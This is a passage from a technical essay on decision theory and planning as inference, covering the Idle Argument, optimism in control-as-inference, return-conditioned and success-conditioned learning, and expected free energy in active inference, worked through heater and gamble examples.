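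Hájek seems to have the stronger case on whether an agent can have probabilities for its own actions, because the betting arguments show only that bets cannot measure them. But Spohn's point that these probabilities don't help the agent choose still holds for a simple choice like the heater. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to turning it on. Its overall forecast for "warm" is then 0.65, which has a divergence of 0.227 from the target. That number does not help the agent choose, because it still has to compare the divergence for turning the heater on (0.044) with the divergence for leaving it off (1.033), and neither depends on the 0.7.

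Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, which Hájek cites in favour of such probabilities, also requires the agent to predict the result of each option before it starts deliberating. The agent gives each option a probability, raises the probabilities of those that do better than its current mixture, and repeats this until the probabilities settle. For the heater, the probability of "on" would climb towards one because 0.044 is better than any mixture of 0.044 and 1.033.

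In harder cases, the agent's choice is evidence about the world. For example, agents inclined to turn on the heater may tend to be in badly insulated rooms. The agent's probability for its own act may then affect its estimate of what the heater would achieve, and Hájek argues that some versions of decision theory need such probabilities for this reason. Even then, the agent has to compare what would happen under different acts.

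Part of the dispute may be about wording. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the thesis as the claim that a deliberating agent should ignore predictions of its own choice, which is different from the claim that it cannot have any. According to Hájek, the philosopher Huw Price later suggested that a deliberating agent could have probabilities for its own choices in a "muted" form that did not guide its decision. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, propose a valid core for the thesis and attribute some of the apparent disagreement to terminology. The argument about the heater requires only that a prediction of one's choice cannot replace a comparison of the options.

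### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers discussed a similar argument about illness, which Cicero calls the inactive argument in *de Fato*, a dialogue on fate from 44 BC. It is now usually called the Idle Argument or the Lazy Argument. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, even if you see one. Seeing a doctor is therefore pointless. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without fate, starting from the claim that "you will recover" has always been either true or false.

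Aristotle wrote that if everything that happens were necessary, "there would be no need to deliberate or to take trouble". Hafner and colleagues draw a very similar conclusion about intervening.

The two halves of the Idle Argument correspond to the two ties in the heater example. A patient fated to recover is like an agent that assumes 0.9 whatever it does, and one fated to stay ill is like an agent that assumes 0.3. In each case, the reasoning moves from "this will happen" to "this will happen whatever I do". The first statement is about the actual future, while the second also covers futures in which the patient or the agent acts differently.

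The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this step. He distinguished events that will occur regardless of what anybody does from events that are fated together with their causes. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent. Similarly, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can still be true of a patient who is certain to seek treatment and recover.

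That conditional statement is like the heater's 0.3, which describes what would happen with the heater off even if the agent is bound to turn it on. A program whose code fully determines its output is such an agent. Its choice is fixed in advance, but it chooses by comparing the alternatives, and it would have chosen differently if the comparison had favored another option.

Carneades, a sceptic of the Academy, rejected Chrysippus' answer, arguing that if an unbroken chain of earlier causes produced everything, nothing would be in our power. In an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fatalism, Hugh Rice says that Chrysippus' reply to the Idle Argument seems exactly right, but adds that fatalism might threaten deliberation in other ways. The argument about the heater does not depend on who is right. It concerns what an agent should include in its calculation, which a designer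 can correct without taking a position on free will.

The Idle Argument also starts from whatever will in fact happen, which the patient doesn't know, whereas the mistaken agent uses what its designer wanted to happen as a forecast. An active inference agent needs some safeguard against this confusion because its designer writes preferences as predictions. So does a planner that assumes success and infers which actions would have led to it, because it can wrongly conclude that chance events will go well, an error called optimistic inference.

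Chrysippus' answer is also less useful to someone who still has to decide. It explains how calling a doctor can matter in a world ruled by fate, but a patient who doesn't know what is fated can't use it to work out whether to call one. The patient needs to know the chances of recovery with and without the doctor to decide.

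## Planning by assuming success

An agent that assumes it will succeed whatever it does has no reason to act. A planner can make a smaller version of this mistake and still choose between actions. It supposes that it has reached its goal, then infers which actions probably led there. This method, called planning as inference, lets researchers find actions with the same algorithms that infer hidden causes from data.

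Suppose the agent in the cold room starts with equal probabilities for "heater on" and "heater off", then assumes that the next reading is "warm". Bayes' rule raises the probability of "on" to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73, so the inference favours heating, as it should. But the assumption also changes the agent's beliefs about the room. In the version of the example that followed Savage, the room had a 0.2 probability of staying cold even with the heater on. Assuming a warm reading reduces that probability to zero, so the agent infers that it was lucky with the room as well as that it turned on the heater.

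The inferred luck doesn't change which action is better here, but in other problems it does. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains that conditioning on a goal leads to optimistic inference, which favours courses of events in which chance delivers the goal, even if the agent could not have made that likely.

### Optimality variables

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the standard construction. The model contains states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to every time step, which is "yes" if the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is e raised to the reward for that step. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, and a designer can ensure this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every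 reward.

The agent then treats "every step was optimal" as if it had observed it. Under this condition, the probability of a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) is

P(trajectory | every step optimal) ∝ P(chance events in the trajectory) × exp(total reward).

This is the target distribution of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, including its copy of the environment's dynamics.

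To find the actions, the agent works backwards from the last step. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the probability that all remaining steps are optimal, starting from state s. The value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(next state)],

where r is the immediate reward and E is the average over the possible next states. If the agent had no preference among actions beforehand, it now chooses each one with a probability proportional to exp Q. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses r + E[V(next state)] instead, which averages the values themselves and not their exponentials.

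In a deterministic environment, each action leads to only one next state, so log E[exp V] equals V and the two formulas agree. Assuming success cannot distort chance events because there are none. The most probable trajectory is also the one with the highest reward, so inference and planning give the same answer.

When several next states are possible, the exponential gives most of the weight to the best one, so an excellent outcome can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely and the alternatives are terrible. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic and the behaviour risk-seeking.

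### An example with a gamble

Suppose an agent must choose once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always scores −9. The risky action scores 0 with a probability of 0.01 and −20 otherwise, so its expected score is 0.99 × (−20) = −19.8. To get the higher average score, the agent should choose the safe action.

Exact inference values the risky action at

log(0.01 × e^0 + 0.99 × e^(−20)) = −4.6,

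and the safe action at −9. If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, the agent takes the gamble with a probability of 0.988.

The agent's beliefs about the gamble explain why. Given that it took the risky action and that the step was optimal, the probability of the lucky outcome is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × e^(−20)) = 0.9999998.

The agent treats a one-in-a-hundred chance as nearly certain. The trajectories it infers score about −0.1, averaged over both actions, but when it acts on this inference in the real environment, it scores about −19.7 on average.

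The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly. The risky action gives the optimality variable a higher probability of being "yes", 0.01 compared with e^(−9), or about 0.0001. If the scores were logarithms of the agent's chances of survival, the gamble would be the right choice because it would make survival more likely. The mistake is to use this calculation when the scores are quantities to be averaged, such as money or time.

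### Holding chance fixed

Levine explains that the error arises because exact inference treats the agent as if it could change not only its own actions but also the probabilities of chance events. Changing those probabilities carries a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the altered probabilities from the real ones. The table shows what the agent would gain by altering the odds of the gamble.

| Assumed probability of the lucky outcome | Average score | Price of altering the odds | Total |
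|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the real odds) | −19.8 | 0 | −19.8 |
| 0.1 | −18.0 | 0.14 | −18.1 |
| 0.5 | −10.0 | 1.61 | −11.6 |
| 0.9999998 | 0.0 | 4.61 | −4.6 |

The total in the last row is the highest for any odds the agent could assume, and it is the value that exact inference gives to the risky action. Assuming that the lucky outcome is almost certain adds a penalty of 4.6 nats, which is much smaller than the expected loss of nearly 20. But a real agent can't improve its odds by assuming better ones.

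The solution is to hold the environment's transition probabilities at their real values and optimise only the policy. Only the first row of the table is then available. The value of an action goes back to r + E[V(next state)], so the agent compares −19.8 for the gamble with −9 for the alternative and gambles about once in 49,000 choices. It still gambles occasionally because the objective is now the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, which rewards some randomness in its choices.

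In Hafner and colleagues' terms, the actual distribution must contain the real dynamics, and the parameters φ that an optimiser can change must not include them. The dynamics then appear in both the actual and target distributions, and cancel. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) makes the same point about methods that approximate the posterior. If the method can change only the policy, the dynamics stay as the agent modelled them. If it can change the dynamics, and treats the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities as independent of its beliefs about the sequence of states, the inferred dynamics shift probability towards next states with high value.

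The repaired agent therefore makes better decisions by approximating the posterior less accurately. In the example, its final distribution is 4.4 nats away from the exact posterior. Levine found the repair "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the convenient framework of conditioning in a probabilistic model, although it is still variational inference with a restricted family of distributions.

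### Four kinds of inference

Researchers have used the term "planning as inference" for several different calculations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares them by writing each as a search for the distribution over states and actions that maximises an average log probability, which includes the rewards, plus an entropy term. The calculations differ only in the entropy term.

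| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The total weight of all trajectories | Entropy of actions and chance outcomes |
| Planning | The best policy | Entropy of chance outcomes only |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions | As for marginal inference, minus the entropy of each action |
| MAP | The single most probable trajectory | None |

A maximum a posteriori (MAP) planner finds the single most probable trajectory given the evidence, so it chooses the chance events along with the actions. Marginal MAP averages over chance events but fixes the actions in advance.

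That commitment can lower an agent's chance of success. Suppose an agent will watch a fair coin land and must then name the side that came up. With a policy of naming whatever it sees, the agent always succeeds. If it must fix its answer before the toss, its chance of success is 0.5, which is the value marginal MAP would give the game. The same difference appears in the entropy terms, where the marginal MAP term equals the planning term minus the mutual information between states and actions. The mutual information measures how much the agent's actions depend on what it sees.

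For any problem, the best values that the methods find come in a fixed order:

MAP ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal.

A version of marginal inference that gives every action an equal prior probability also produces a value no higher than that of marginal MAP. In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all give the same value. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the older methods suit environments with little randomness. Marginal MAP gives the closest lower bound on the planning value, but calculating it exactly is intractable even for problems where planning inference is easy.

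Choosing planning inference doesn't by itself remove the optimism. The method maximises

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)],

where λ sets the appetite for risk. With λ = 1, it values the gamble at −4.6 and takes it, just as Levine's exact inference does. With λ = 0.1, the gamble's value falls to −19.4. The preference switches to the safe action when λ drops below about 0.51. As λ approaches zero, the method maximises the ordinary expected reward, and the optimisation becomes a linear programme whose constraints hold the transition probabilities at their real values.

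Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared the types of inference on 5,000 artificial problems, each small enough to calculate exact answers for every type. Each problem had four time steps, two possible actions and a single reward at the end, and the researchers varied how random the transitions were. They also ran value belief propagation, an approximate form of planning inference that they had designed for problems with very many states. When the transitions were highly random, this approximate method estimated values and chose actions better than even exact marginal MAP. When the transitions were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because the approximation then caused more error than using the wrong type of inference.

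Another test measured how much reward an agent loses by planning without reacting. The agent had to be at a goal location at the last of seven time steps, and it controlled a dial with settings from 0 to 5. At 5, the agent could jump to the goal from any other location, but the right action depended on where it was. At 0, any move from another location led to the goal. Arriving with the dial at 5 earned 1, while arriving with a lower setting earned 0.33. The agent's location changed at random while it waited, so an agent following a fixed plan could not know in advance which final action would work.

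Value belief propagation left the dial at 5, waited, and jumped to the goal at the end for a reward of 1. A planner based on marginal MAP spent its first five actions turning the dial down to 0 and earned 0.33. It replanned at every step, so it could have reacted at the end, but it did not account for this when valuing its earlier actions. A perfect MAP planner would have averaged about 0.13.

The researchers also tested the methods on six types of problem from a 2011 planning competition, with ten instances of each type and 30 simulations per instance. Value belief propagation roughly matched the best method on every type. It had a clear advantage over the marginal MAP planner on the two types with substantial randomness, which were a version of the Game of Life and maintaining a computer network. But none of the competition problems was as random as the artificial ones on which value belief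 propagation did best, so they are a weaker test of the theory.

### Inferring policies instead of trajectories

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026), a more recent proposal, treats the policy as the unknown that the agent infers. Each policy gets a probability proportional to e raised to its expected total reward, so the agent averages over chance before applying the exponential. Levine's exact inference applies the exponential first, which allows a rare piece of luck to dominate the result. For the gamble, Tolpin's method gives playing safe a weight of e^(−9) and taking the risk a weight of e^(−19.8), so optimistic inference cannot arise.

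With a single choice, this gives the same probabilities as Levine's repaired method. Tolpin shows that the methods differ when an agent can return to the same state. Suppose one action ends the task with a reward of 1, while the other earns nothing and returns the agent to the same choice with probability 0.5. Policy inference chooses the rewarding action with probability 0.73. The repaired method chooses it with probability only 0.55, because returning gives the agent another chance to collect the bonus for random behaviour.

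Exact inference over policies is impractical for large problems, so Tolpin approximates it by simulating ten candidate policies at a time. This can reintroduce the problem of luck, since one candidate may look better only because its simulation went well. To prevent this, Tolpin gives candidates the same result whenever they take the same action on the same visit to a state.

The effect appears in a small grid world where the agent moves on slippery ground near a goal worth 5 and a swamp worth −5. The learned policy mostly stepped away from the swamp when the candidates shared the same random draws. When each candidate had its own draws, the policy often took the shortest path to the goal and risked slipping into the swamp.

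Policy inference had mixed results on harder problems. At blackjack, where the best policy loses 0.06 per game on average, it lost 0.19. A standard method that rewards random behaviour lost 0.32 at its default setting but only 0.08 after Tolpin reduced that reward. On the easiest instance of a driving problem with flat tyres, policy inference reached the goal in 47% of attempts. Dividing all the rewards by five raised this to 57%, although rescaling them does not change which policy is best. Tolpin takes the size of the rewards to express how strongly the agent prefers one policy to another, and presents the work as a way of formulating planning rather than a better optimiser.

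### Policies that imitate good results

The same optimism can affect an agent that learns from records without an explicit model. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a well-known example. Designers train a network to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward that eventually followed. To use it, they ask for a high total reward and let the agent take the action that the network predicts. This is called return conditioning, and by Bayes' rule it amounts to

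P(action | state, return) = P(action | state) × P(return | state, action) / P(return | state).

The second factor on the right is high for any action that often came before the requested return, whether through skill or luck.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the problem with three actions that the recorded agent had chosen equally often. One always earned 1. Another earned 1 half the time but averaged −2.5 overall. A third of the records with a return of exactly 1 came from this gamble. An agent that imitates those records therefore gambles a third of the time, and averages (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. In their experiment, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best, although an average of 1 was possible.

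Paster and colleagues also proved when an agent can reliably get the result it asks for. Knowing that a trajectory achieved the result must give no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Total reward usually fails this test because a high total is evidence of luck. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups whose labels don't help a second network predict the environment's next response. It then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average and trains the policy on those averages. A lucky gamble goes into the same group as the unlucky ones, so its high return is averaged with their low ones and the gamble no longer looks attractive.

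ESPER earned the full 1 in the gambling problem. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won 81% of games, compared with 57% for the Decision Transformer and 70% for a strong method that estimates the value of actions. The Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all five million steps of data than on 5% of them. However, ESPER depends on learning a good model of the environment, and its grouping step can be unstable to train.

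In the same year, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave a bound on the shortfall between the return that a designer requests and the average return that the agent achieves. With unlimited data, it is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where ε is the largest probability that the environment departs from its usual response to an action, α is the probability of the requested return in the records, and H is the number of steps. (The theorem also requires the designer to lower the request as rewards come in.) If ε is zero, the shortfall is zero, even if the agent starts in a random state.

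A small ε gives little protection if the requested return is also rare. Suppose one action always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. An agent asked for a return of 1 will always choose the second action, because the first never produced that return. It will earn 0.1 on average instead of 0.9. Asking for 0.9 would fix this case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe cases in which no requested return leads to the best policy.

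They also found that return conditioning has problems even in deterministic environments. The records may need to contain exponentially many trajectories before one achieves the desired return. Return conditioning also cannot, in general, combine the good parts of two mediocre trajectories, which methods that estimate values one step at a time can do.

Return conditioning remains in use. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an agent can pursue several objectives at once if the designer requests a return for each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists imitating lucky trajectories as a fundamental limitation of the method.

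### When conditioning on success is sound

Much of the recent work concerns a simpler procedure, in which a designer keeps only the successful trajectories and trains the agent to imitate their actions. Developers of language models do this when they train a model on its own correct answers. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that an agent that imitates these actions exactly is at least as likely to succeed as the policy that produced the data.

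Suppose a policy turns the heater on half the time, which gives "warm" readings with probability 0.55. Imitating the actions that came before "warm" readings raises the probability of "on" to 0.73 and that of "warm" to 0.66, a relative improvement of 21%. Russo shows that the first-order relative improvement always equals the χ² divergence, which measures how much the policy changed, and also equals a measure of how much the choice of action affects success. For a single choice like this one, the first-order improvement is the whole improvement.

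The guarantee is relative to the old policy, not the best possible one. In one counterexample from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an action that succeeds 90% of the time makes up only 10% of the records, and an action that succeeds 10% of the time makes up the rest. Imitating the successes gives each action a probability of 0.5, so the agent succeeds half the time. This is much better than the original policy's success rate of 0.18 but far below the possible 0.9. If the agent collects new data and repeats the procedure, its success rate rises to 0.82.

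Progress can also be extremely slow. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Starting from an even mixture, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the possible gain. A designer can detect this failure because the policy barely changes.

Over several steps, successful trajectories contain both good actions and what Russo calls "lucky draws" from the environment. The new policy can copy the actions but not the luck, so it may reach the situations in those trajectories less often than one would expect from the records. This discrepancy disappears in a deterministic environment. Russo counts text generation by a language model as such a case, because each piece of text the model chooses is simply added to what it has already written.

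The guarantee also depends on what counts as success. For the earlier gamble, suppose a designer labels any score above −5 a success. The risky action occasionally succeeds but the safe one never does, so the imitator always gambles. Its average score falls to −19.8, from −14.4 for an even mixture of the two actions. The probability of success rises, as the theorem guarantees, but the designer wanted a high average score. Russo warns that such thresholds can speed up improvement while making the agent's goal diverge from the true objective.

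A better label makes the probability of success rise linearly with the score, from 0 at −20 to 1 at 0. The safe action then succeeds with probability 0.55 and the risky one with probability 0.01. Starting from the even mixture, imitation chooses the safe action 98% of the time and has an average score of −9.2. The agent still conditions on success, but an unlikely high score now counts only in proportion to its probability.

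Imitating only successes discards any information in the failures. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) studied training that imitates successes and also pushes the probability of successful actions above that of failed ones by a set margin. They proved that, for problems with a single decision, this method does at least as well as imitating successes alone if the margin and the weight on imitation are large enough. With a small margin, it can do worse. They also constructed a problem with several decisions in which imitating successes alone does better at every setting of the margin and the weight, so the guarantee does not extend to longer tasks in general.

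## Active inference: preferences written as predictions

In planning as inference, the agent assumes it has reached a goal and infers which actions led there. Active inference has no separate goal. Instead, the agent's model assigns high probability to the inputs the agent prefers, and the agent acts to make them occur. For example, a person "expects" a warm room, sees that the thermometer reads "cold", and turns on the heater to correct the mismatch. This expectation looks much like the assumption that left the agent in the cold room with no reason to act.

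### Why write a wish as a prediction?

Active inference starts from the fact that an animal survives only while its temperature and other vital quantities stay within narrow ranges. It therefore spends most of its time in a small share of its possible states. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, conclude that organisms must keep their average surprisal low. They measure surprisal against the organism's own model, and write every constraint the organism must satisfy into that model as a prior belief. A body temperature of 39.8 degrees is then surprising because the model gives it a low probability.

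In practice, the agent minimises variational free energy in place of surprisal. But variational free energy covers only inputs that have already arrived. Parr and Friston show that if an agent uses it alone to choose between plans before observing anything, each plan's score contains only complexity, which is the divergence of the agent's beliefs about future states from the model's forecast for that plan. The agent with the heater can reduce this to zero for both plans by believing the correct forecasts, 0.8 for "on" and 0.3 for "off". The plans then tie, because the score does not compare these predictions with the agent's preferences.

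Parr and Friston call this "an unsatisfying result" and give the agent a prior belief that it will choose plans with a low expected free energy, a score for inputs that have not yet arrived. They argue by reductio that if an agent that minimises free energy lacked this belief, it would infer other plans and carry them out, so it would not minimise free energy after all. The argument assumes that the agent carries out whatever plan it infers. It also leaves open how to score inputs that the agent has not received, so the definition of expected free energy needs its own defence.

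### Risk and ambiguity

Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give the usual definition. For each plan,

expected free energy = KL[predicted inputs given the plan || preferred inputs] + average entropy of the inputs given the state.

The first term, risk, is the divergence of the inputs the agent predicts for that plan from the inputs it prefers. The second term, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would still be about its inputs if it knew the state of the world. A plan that leads to states with unreliable readings has high ambiguity.

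In an example that involves both terms, the heater affects the state of the room instead of directly affecting the reading. The room is warm with a probability of 0.8 if the heater is on and 0.3 if it is off. The agent reads the earlier thermometer, which shows "warm" with a probability of 0.9 in a warm room and 0.2 in a cold one. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to a "warm" reading.

| | Heater on | Heater off |
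|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a "warm" reading | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Risk | 0.082 | 0.725 |
| Ambiguity | 0.360 | 0.448 |
| Expected free energy | 0.442 | 1.173 |

Most of the difference comes from the risk. The ambiguity also favours heating slightly, because this thermometer is more reliable in a warm room. If the thermometer worked better in the cold, the ambiguity would count against heating.

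The agent then samples a plan, giving each one a probability proportional to e raised to minus its expected free energy. Here it turns on the heater about two times in three. Multiplying the scores by a constant larger than one would make it choose the better plan more often. After the first action, the agent discards the rest of the plan and scores the options again with its new input. (The literature calls these plans "policies", although each is a fixed sequence of actions.)

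An agent of this kind avoids the error because it predicts its inputs separately for each plan and compares those predictions with a preference distribution that van Oostrum and colleagues describe as "distinct from the generative model". If the thermometer is perfectly reliable, the ambiguity is zero and the two scores equal the divergences in the original heater example, 0.044 and 1.033. The agent "expects" warmth with probability 0.9 only in the sense that it wants this, while it forecasts warmth with probability 0.8 or 0.3, depending on what it does.

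The protection comes from the separate forecasts, not from using expected free energy as the score. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separated an earlier version of active inference into its inference method, action-selection rule and objective. They found that other objectives could replace expected free energy while much of the rest stayed the same.

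### One symbol with two meanings

The worry that a single distribution is being used for both forecasts and preferences does apply to some presentations of the theory. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out that the literature uses the symbol P(o) both for the agent's preference for an input o and for the marginal likelihood, which is the overall probability of that input under the model. Preferences usually stay constant while the agent acts, but the marginal likelihood changes whenever the agent learns something about the state of the world, so the two cannot in general be equal.

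Confusing the marginal likelihood of a reading with the agent's preference for it leads to wrong arithmetic. In the example of the cold reading, the prior probability of a warm room was 0.9 and the thermometer showed "cold". The joint probability of a "cold" reading and a warm room is 0.09, and that of a "cold" reading and a cold room is 0.08. Bayes' rule divides each by the marginal likelihood of "cold", 0.17, which gives 0.529 for a warm room and 0.471 for a cold one. If the agent divides by its preference for "cold" readings, 0.1, it gets 0.9 and 0.8, which add up to 1.7 instead of 1.

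Parr and Friston wrote that the preference is "the same as the evidence" (the marginal likelihood). Champion and colleagues quote this passage in a later version of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* as an example of the confusion, and add that more recent accounts seem to avoid it. To remedy the confusion, they define a forecast distribution, which predicts the future for each plan, and a separate target distribution.

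Even an explicit target can be incoherent. The derivations that Champion and colleagues examine assume that each input has the same probability in a given state in both the target and the forecast. Preferences about states then determine preferences about inputs, and many preferences about inputs match no possible preferences about states. In their example, one input has a probability of 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other, so its target probability must be between 0.4 and 0.6. A target of 0.8 would require giving the two states probabilities of 2 and −1.

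The thermometer in the heated room has the same problem in a milder form. It shows "warm" at most 90% of the time, so a target of 0.9 for "warm" readings implies that the room should certainly be warm. Some versions of expected free energy measure risk over states instead of inputs. Turning the heater on still leaves a 0.2 probability of a cold room, which the implied target rules out, so the risk over states is infinite. It is also infinite with the heater off, so the plans tie. When risk is measured over inputs, the plans score 0.442 with the heater on and 1.173 with it off.

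Champion and colleagues prove that, under the shared assumption, the version with states is never lower than the version with inputs. They also report that only the version with states has a published justification, but two of the four common formulas for expected free energy cannot be derived from it. All four can be derived from the version with inputs, which rests on its intuitive appeal. The published justification starts from an agent that aims to reach its preferences, and expresses this aim by setting the forecast equal to the target at some future time. This is harmless as a statement of the aim, but using it as a forecast for every plan would bring back the original error.

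A designer can still build a working agent by stating preferences over either states or inputs and using the matching formula. As Champion and colleagues say, coherent implementations clearly exist. Problems arise when a designer combines both kinds of preference in one agent, or assumes that a result proved for one formula holds for the other.

### Future inputs as things to infer

Parr and Friston wanted one quantity that would cover both beliefs and plans, instead of variational free energy for the past and expected free energy for the future. Their generalised free energy treats a future input as a hidden variable. The agent has beliefs about tomorrow's reading just as it has beliefs about the state of the room, and the reading becomes known when tomorrow comes. For each future step and each plan,

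generalised free energy = complexity + risk + ambiguity.

The model now includes the preferences, which multiply the probabilities of future inputs. They are flat for past inputs, so they do not change what the agent believes has already happened, but they shift its beliefs about the future towards states that produce preferred inputs. Parr and Friston call this an "optimistic distortion". The complexity term penalizes this distortion by measuring how far the agent's beliefs have moved from what the plan would really be expected to do.

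The original heater example, with a reading that reveals the state exactly, shows how large the distortion can be. The belief with the lowest generalised free energy is then a compromise halfway between the forecast and the preference. (Each probability is proportional to the square root of their product.)

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of "warm" | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Belief after the distortion | 0.857 | 0.663 |
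| Expected free energy with the honest forecast | 0.044 | 1.033 |
| Generalised free energy | 0.020 | 0.486 |

The agent still prefers to heat, but it believes that an unheated room has about a two-thirds chance of being warm, which lowers its estimate of the benefit of heating from 0.99 nats to 0.47. With a prior preference of 0.7 nats against using the heater, it would favour leaving the heater off, even though it would favour heating if its forecasts were undistorted. Generalised free energy therefore contains a partial form of the error. An agent that fully assumed it would reach its target would see no benefit in heating, and the complexity penalty keeps this agent about halfway between that and an undistorted forecast.

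In Parr and Friston's simulation, the difference affected the agents' initial beliefs but not their behaviour. Each agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze, with a reward in either the left or the right arm, and cannot leave an arm once it enters. It can first visit a fourth location, where a cue indicates the arm that holds the reward 90% of the time. An agent with expected free energy and an agent with generalised free energy both visited the cue and then went to the arm it indicated. At the start, both inferred that they would go to the cue next, but the first expected to stay there, while the second expected to end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward. A wrong forecast of that kind does no harm in this maze. The simulation does not test a case like the expensive heater, where optimism can change the choice.

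Parr and Friston think this kind of optimism is useful and perhaps necessary. In their example, people who did not expect to have dinner would have "no reason to shop for ingredients". Hafner and colleagues say nearly the reverse about an agent that believes its inputs will follow the target. But the belief "I will eat dinner" can explain a decision to shop only if dinner depends on shopping.

In the same paper, Parr and Friston ask in what sense the future can cause the past. In the simulation, the agent's belief that it will end up in a rewarding arm makes it more confident that it will be in that arm one step earlier, and so on back to the present. These beliefs then affect which plan it selects. The cause is a present belief about the future, not the future itself, and Parr and Friston add the words "beliefs about" in brackets when they repeat the claim in their conclusion. An ordinary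 planner that works back from a goal does something similar, but here the goal unusually changes the agent's forecast as well as its choice.

### Deriving the score from a single divergence

Kenny reached a single objective by another route. He also treats future observations as hidden variables, but he keeps the model's own forecast of them and minimises the joint divergence. He then asks what happens if one takes the name "expected free energy" literally and averages the variational free energy over future observations. The result is

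expected free energy = joint divergence + entropy of the predicted observations.

This differs from the usual formula, risk plus ambiguity, and Kenny shows that deriving the usual formula from it requires two approximations. The first is that a future observation would not change the agent's belief about the state, which is plainly false for a reliable thermometer. The second replaces the model's joint probability of a state and an observation with the agent's belief about the state given the observation, multiplied by the preference for that observation. Together they imply that states and observations are independent, so the agent could never learn anything from an observation. Yet researchers value the usual formula partly because it rewards informative observations. Kenny calls this "clearly problematic". The objection is to the derivation, and the formula may still be a good way to score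 plans.

Kenny's own objective is a KL divergence, which gives it a practical advantage. Standard variational updates never increase a KL divergence, so an agent that repeats them makes steady progress. Expected free energy is not a divergence under any of its definitions, so it would need a different algorithm. Kenny reports no experiments and says only experiments can show whether the extra entropy term is useful.

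The derivation still needs a separate statement of preferences, because minimising the divergence from the model on its own gives an agent accurate predictions but no preferences. Kenny describes two ways to add them. In the first, the designer specifies a preference distribution over states, and the agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and chooses the plan whose prediction is closest to that distribution. As before, the forecast is kept separate from the target.

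In the second, the model also covers the agent's own actions, and the agent acts by predicting its next action and then taking it. No separate preference appears in the calculation, so the designer has to train the model on data that lead it to predict behaviour that brings about the preferred states in the long run. Such a model can predict a warm room without making the heater seem unnecessary, because it also predicts that the heater will be on and still represents the temperature as depending on the heater. But the agent never compares heating with not heating. It heats only if its training data came from something that heated, and it would copy good and bad habits in those data alike.

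### Matching a target and maximising its probability

Hafner and colleagues drew inspiration from active inference but list three differences between it and their approach. The main one is that their agent tries to match its target by minimising the divergence from it. If the target gives "warm" a probability of 0.9, the agent should make one reading in ten cold. Active inference, they say, instead maximises the probability of the inputs under the target, so the agent should make every reading warm, because that is the most probable reading.

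Adding a second heater shows how matching the target differs from maximising. The heater used so far, now called the weak heater, gives "warm" a probability of 0.8, while a strong heater makes "warm" certain. The divergence from the target is 0.044 nats for the weak heater and −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, for the strong one, so an agent that matches chooses the weak heater. An agent that maximises chooses the strong heater because its average surprisal under the target is lower, at 0.105 nats compared with 0.545 for the weak heater. For each heater, the average surprisal exceeds the divergence by the entropy of the readings, which is 0.500 nats for the weak heater and zero for the strong one.

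If the agent can choose at random, it can do better than either heater alone. If it tosses a fair coin to pick the heater, the probability of "warm" is exactly 0.9 and the divergence is zero. Whether this is sensible depends on what the designer meant by 0.9. If 0.9 describes the normal variation of a healthy system, such as a heart rate, matching it preserves that variation. If the designer only meant that warm is much better than cold, deliberately making the room cold a tenth of the time is a mistake.

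Which action active inference chooses depends on where the randomness in the readings comes from. Suppose the weak heater leaves the room either warm or cold, and the thermometer always shows which. The room's state then explains all the variation in the readings, so the ambiguity is zero. If instead the weak heater always puts the room in the same known lukewarm state, in which the thermometer shows "warm" 80% of the time, all the variation is noise and the ambiguity is 0.500.

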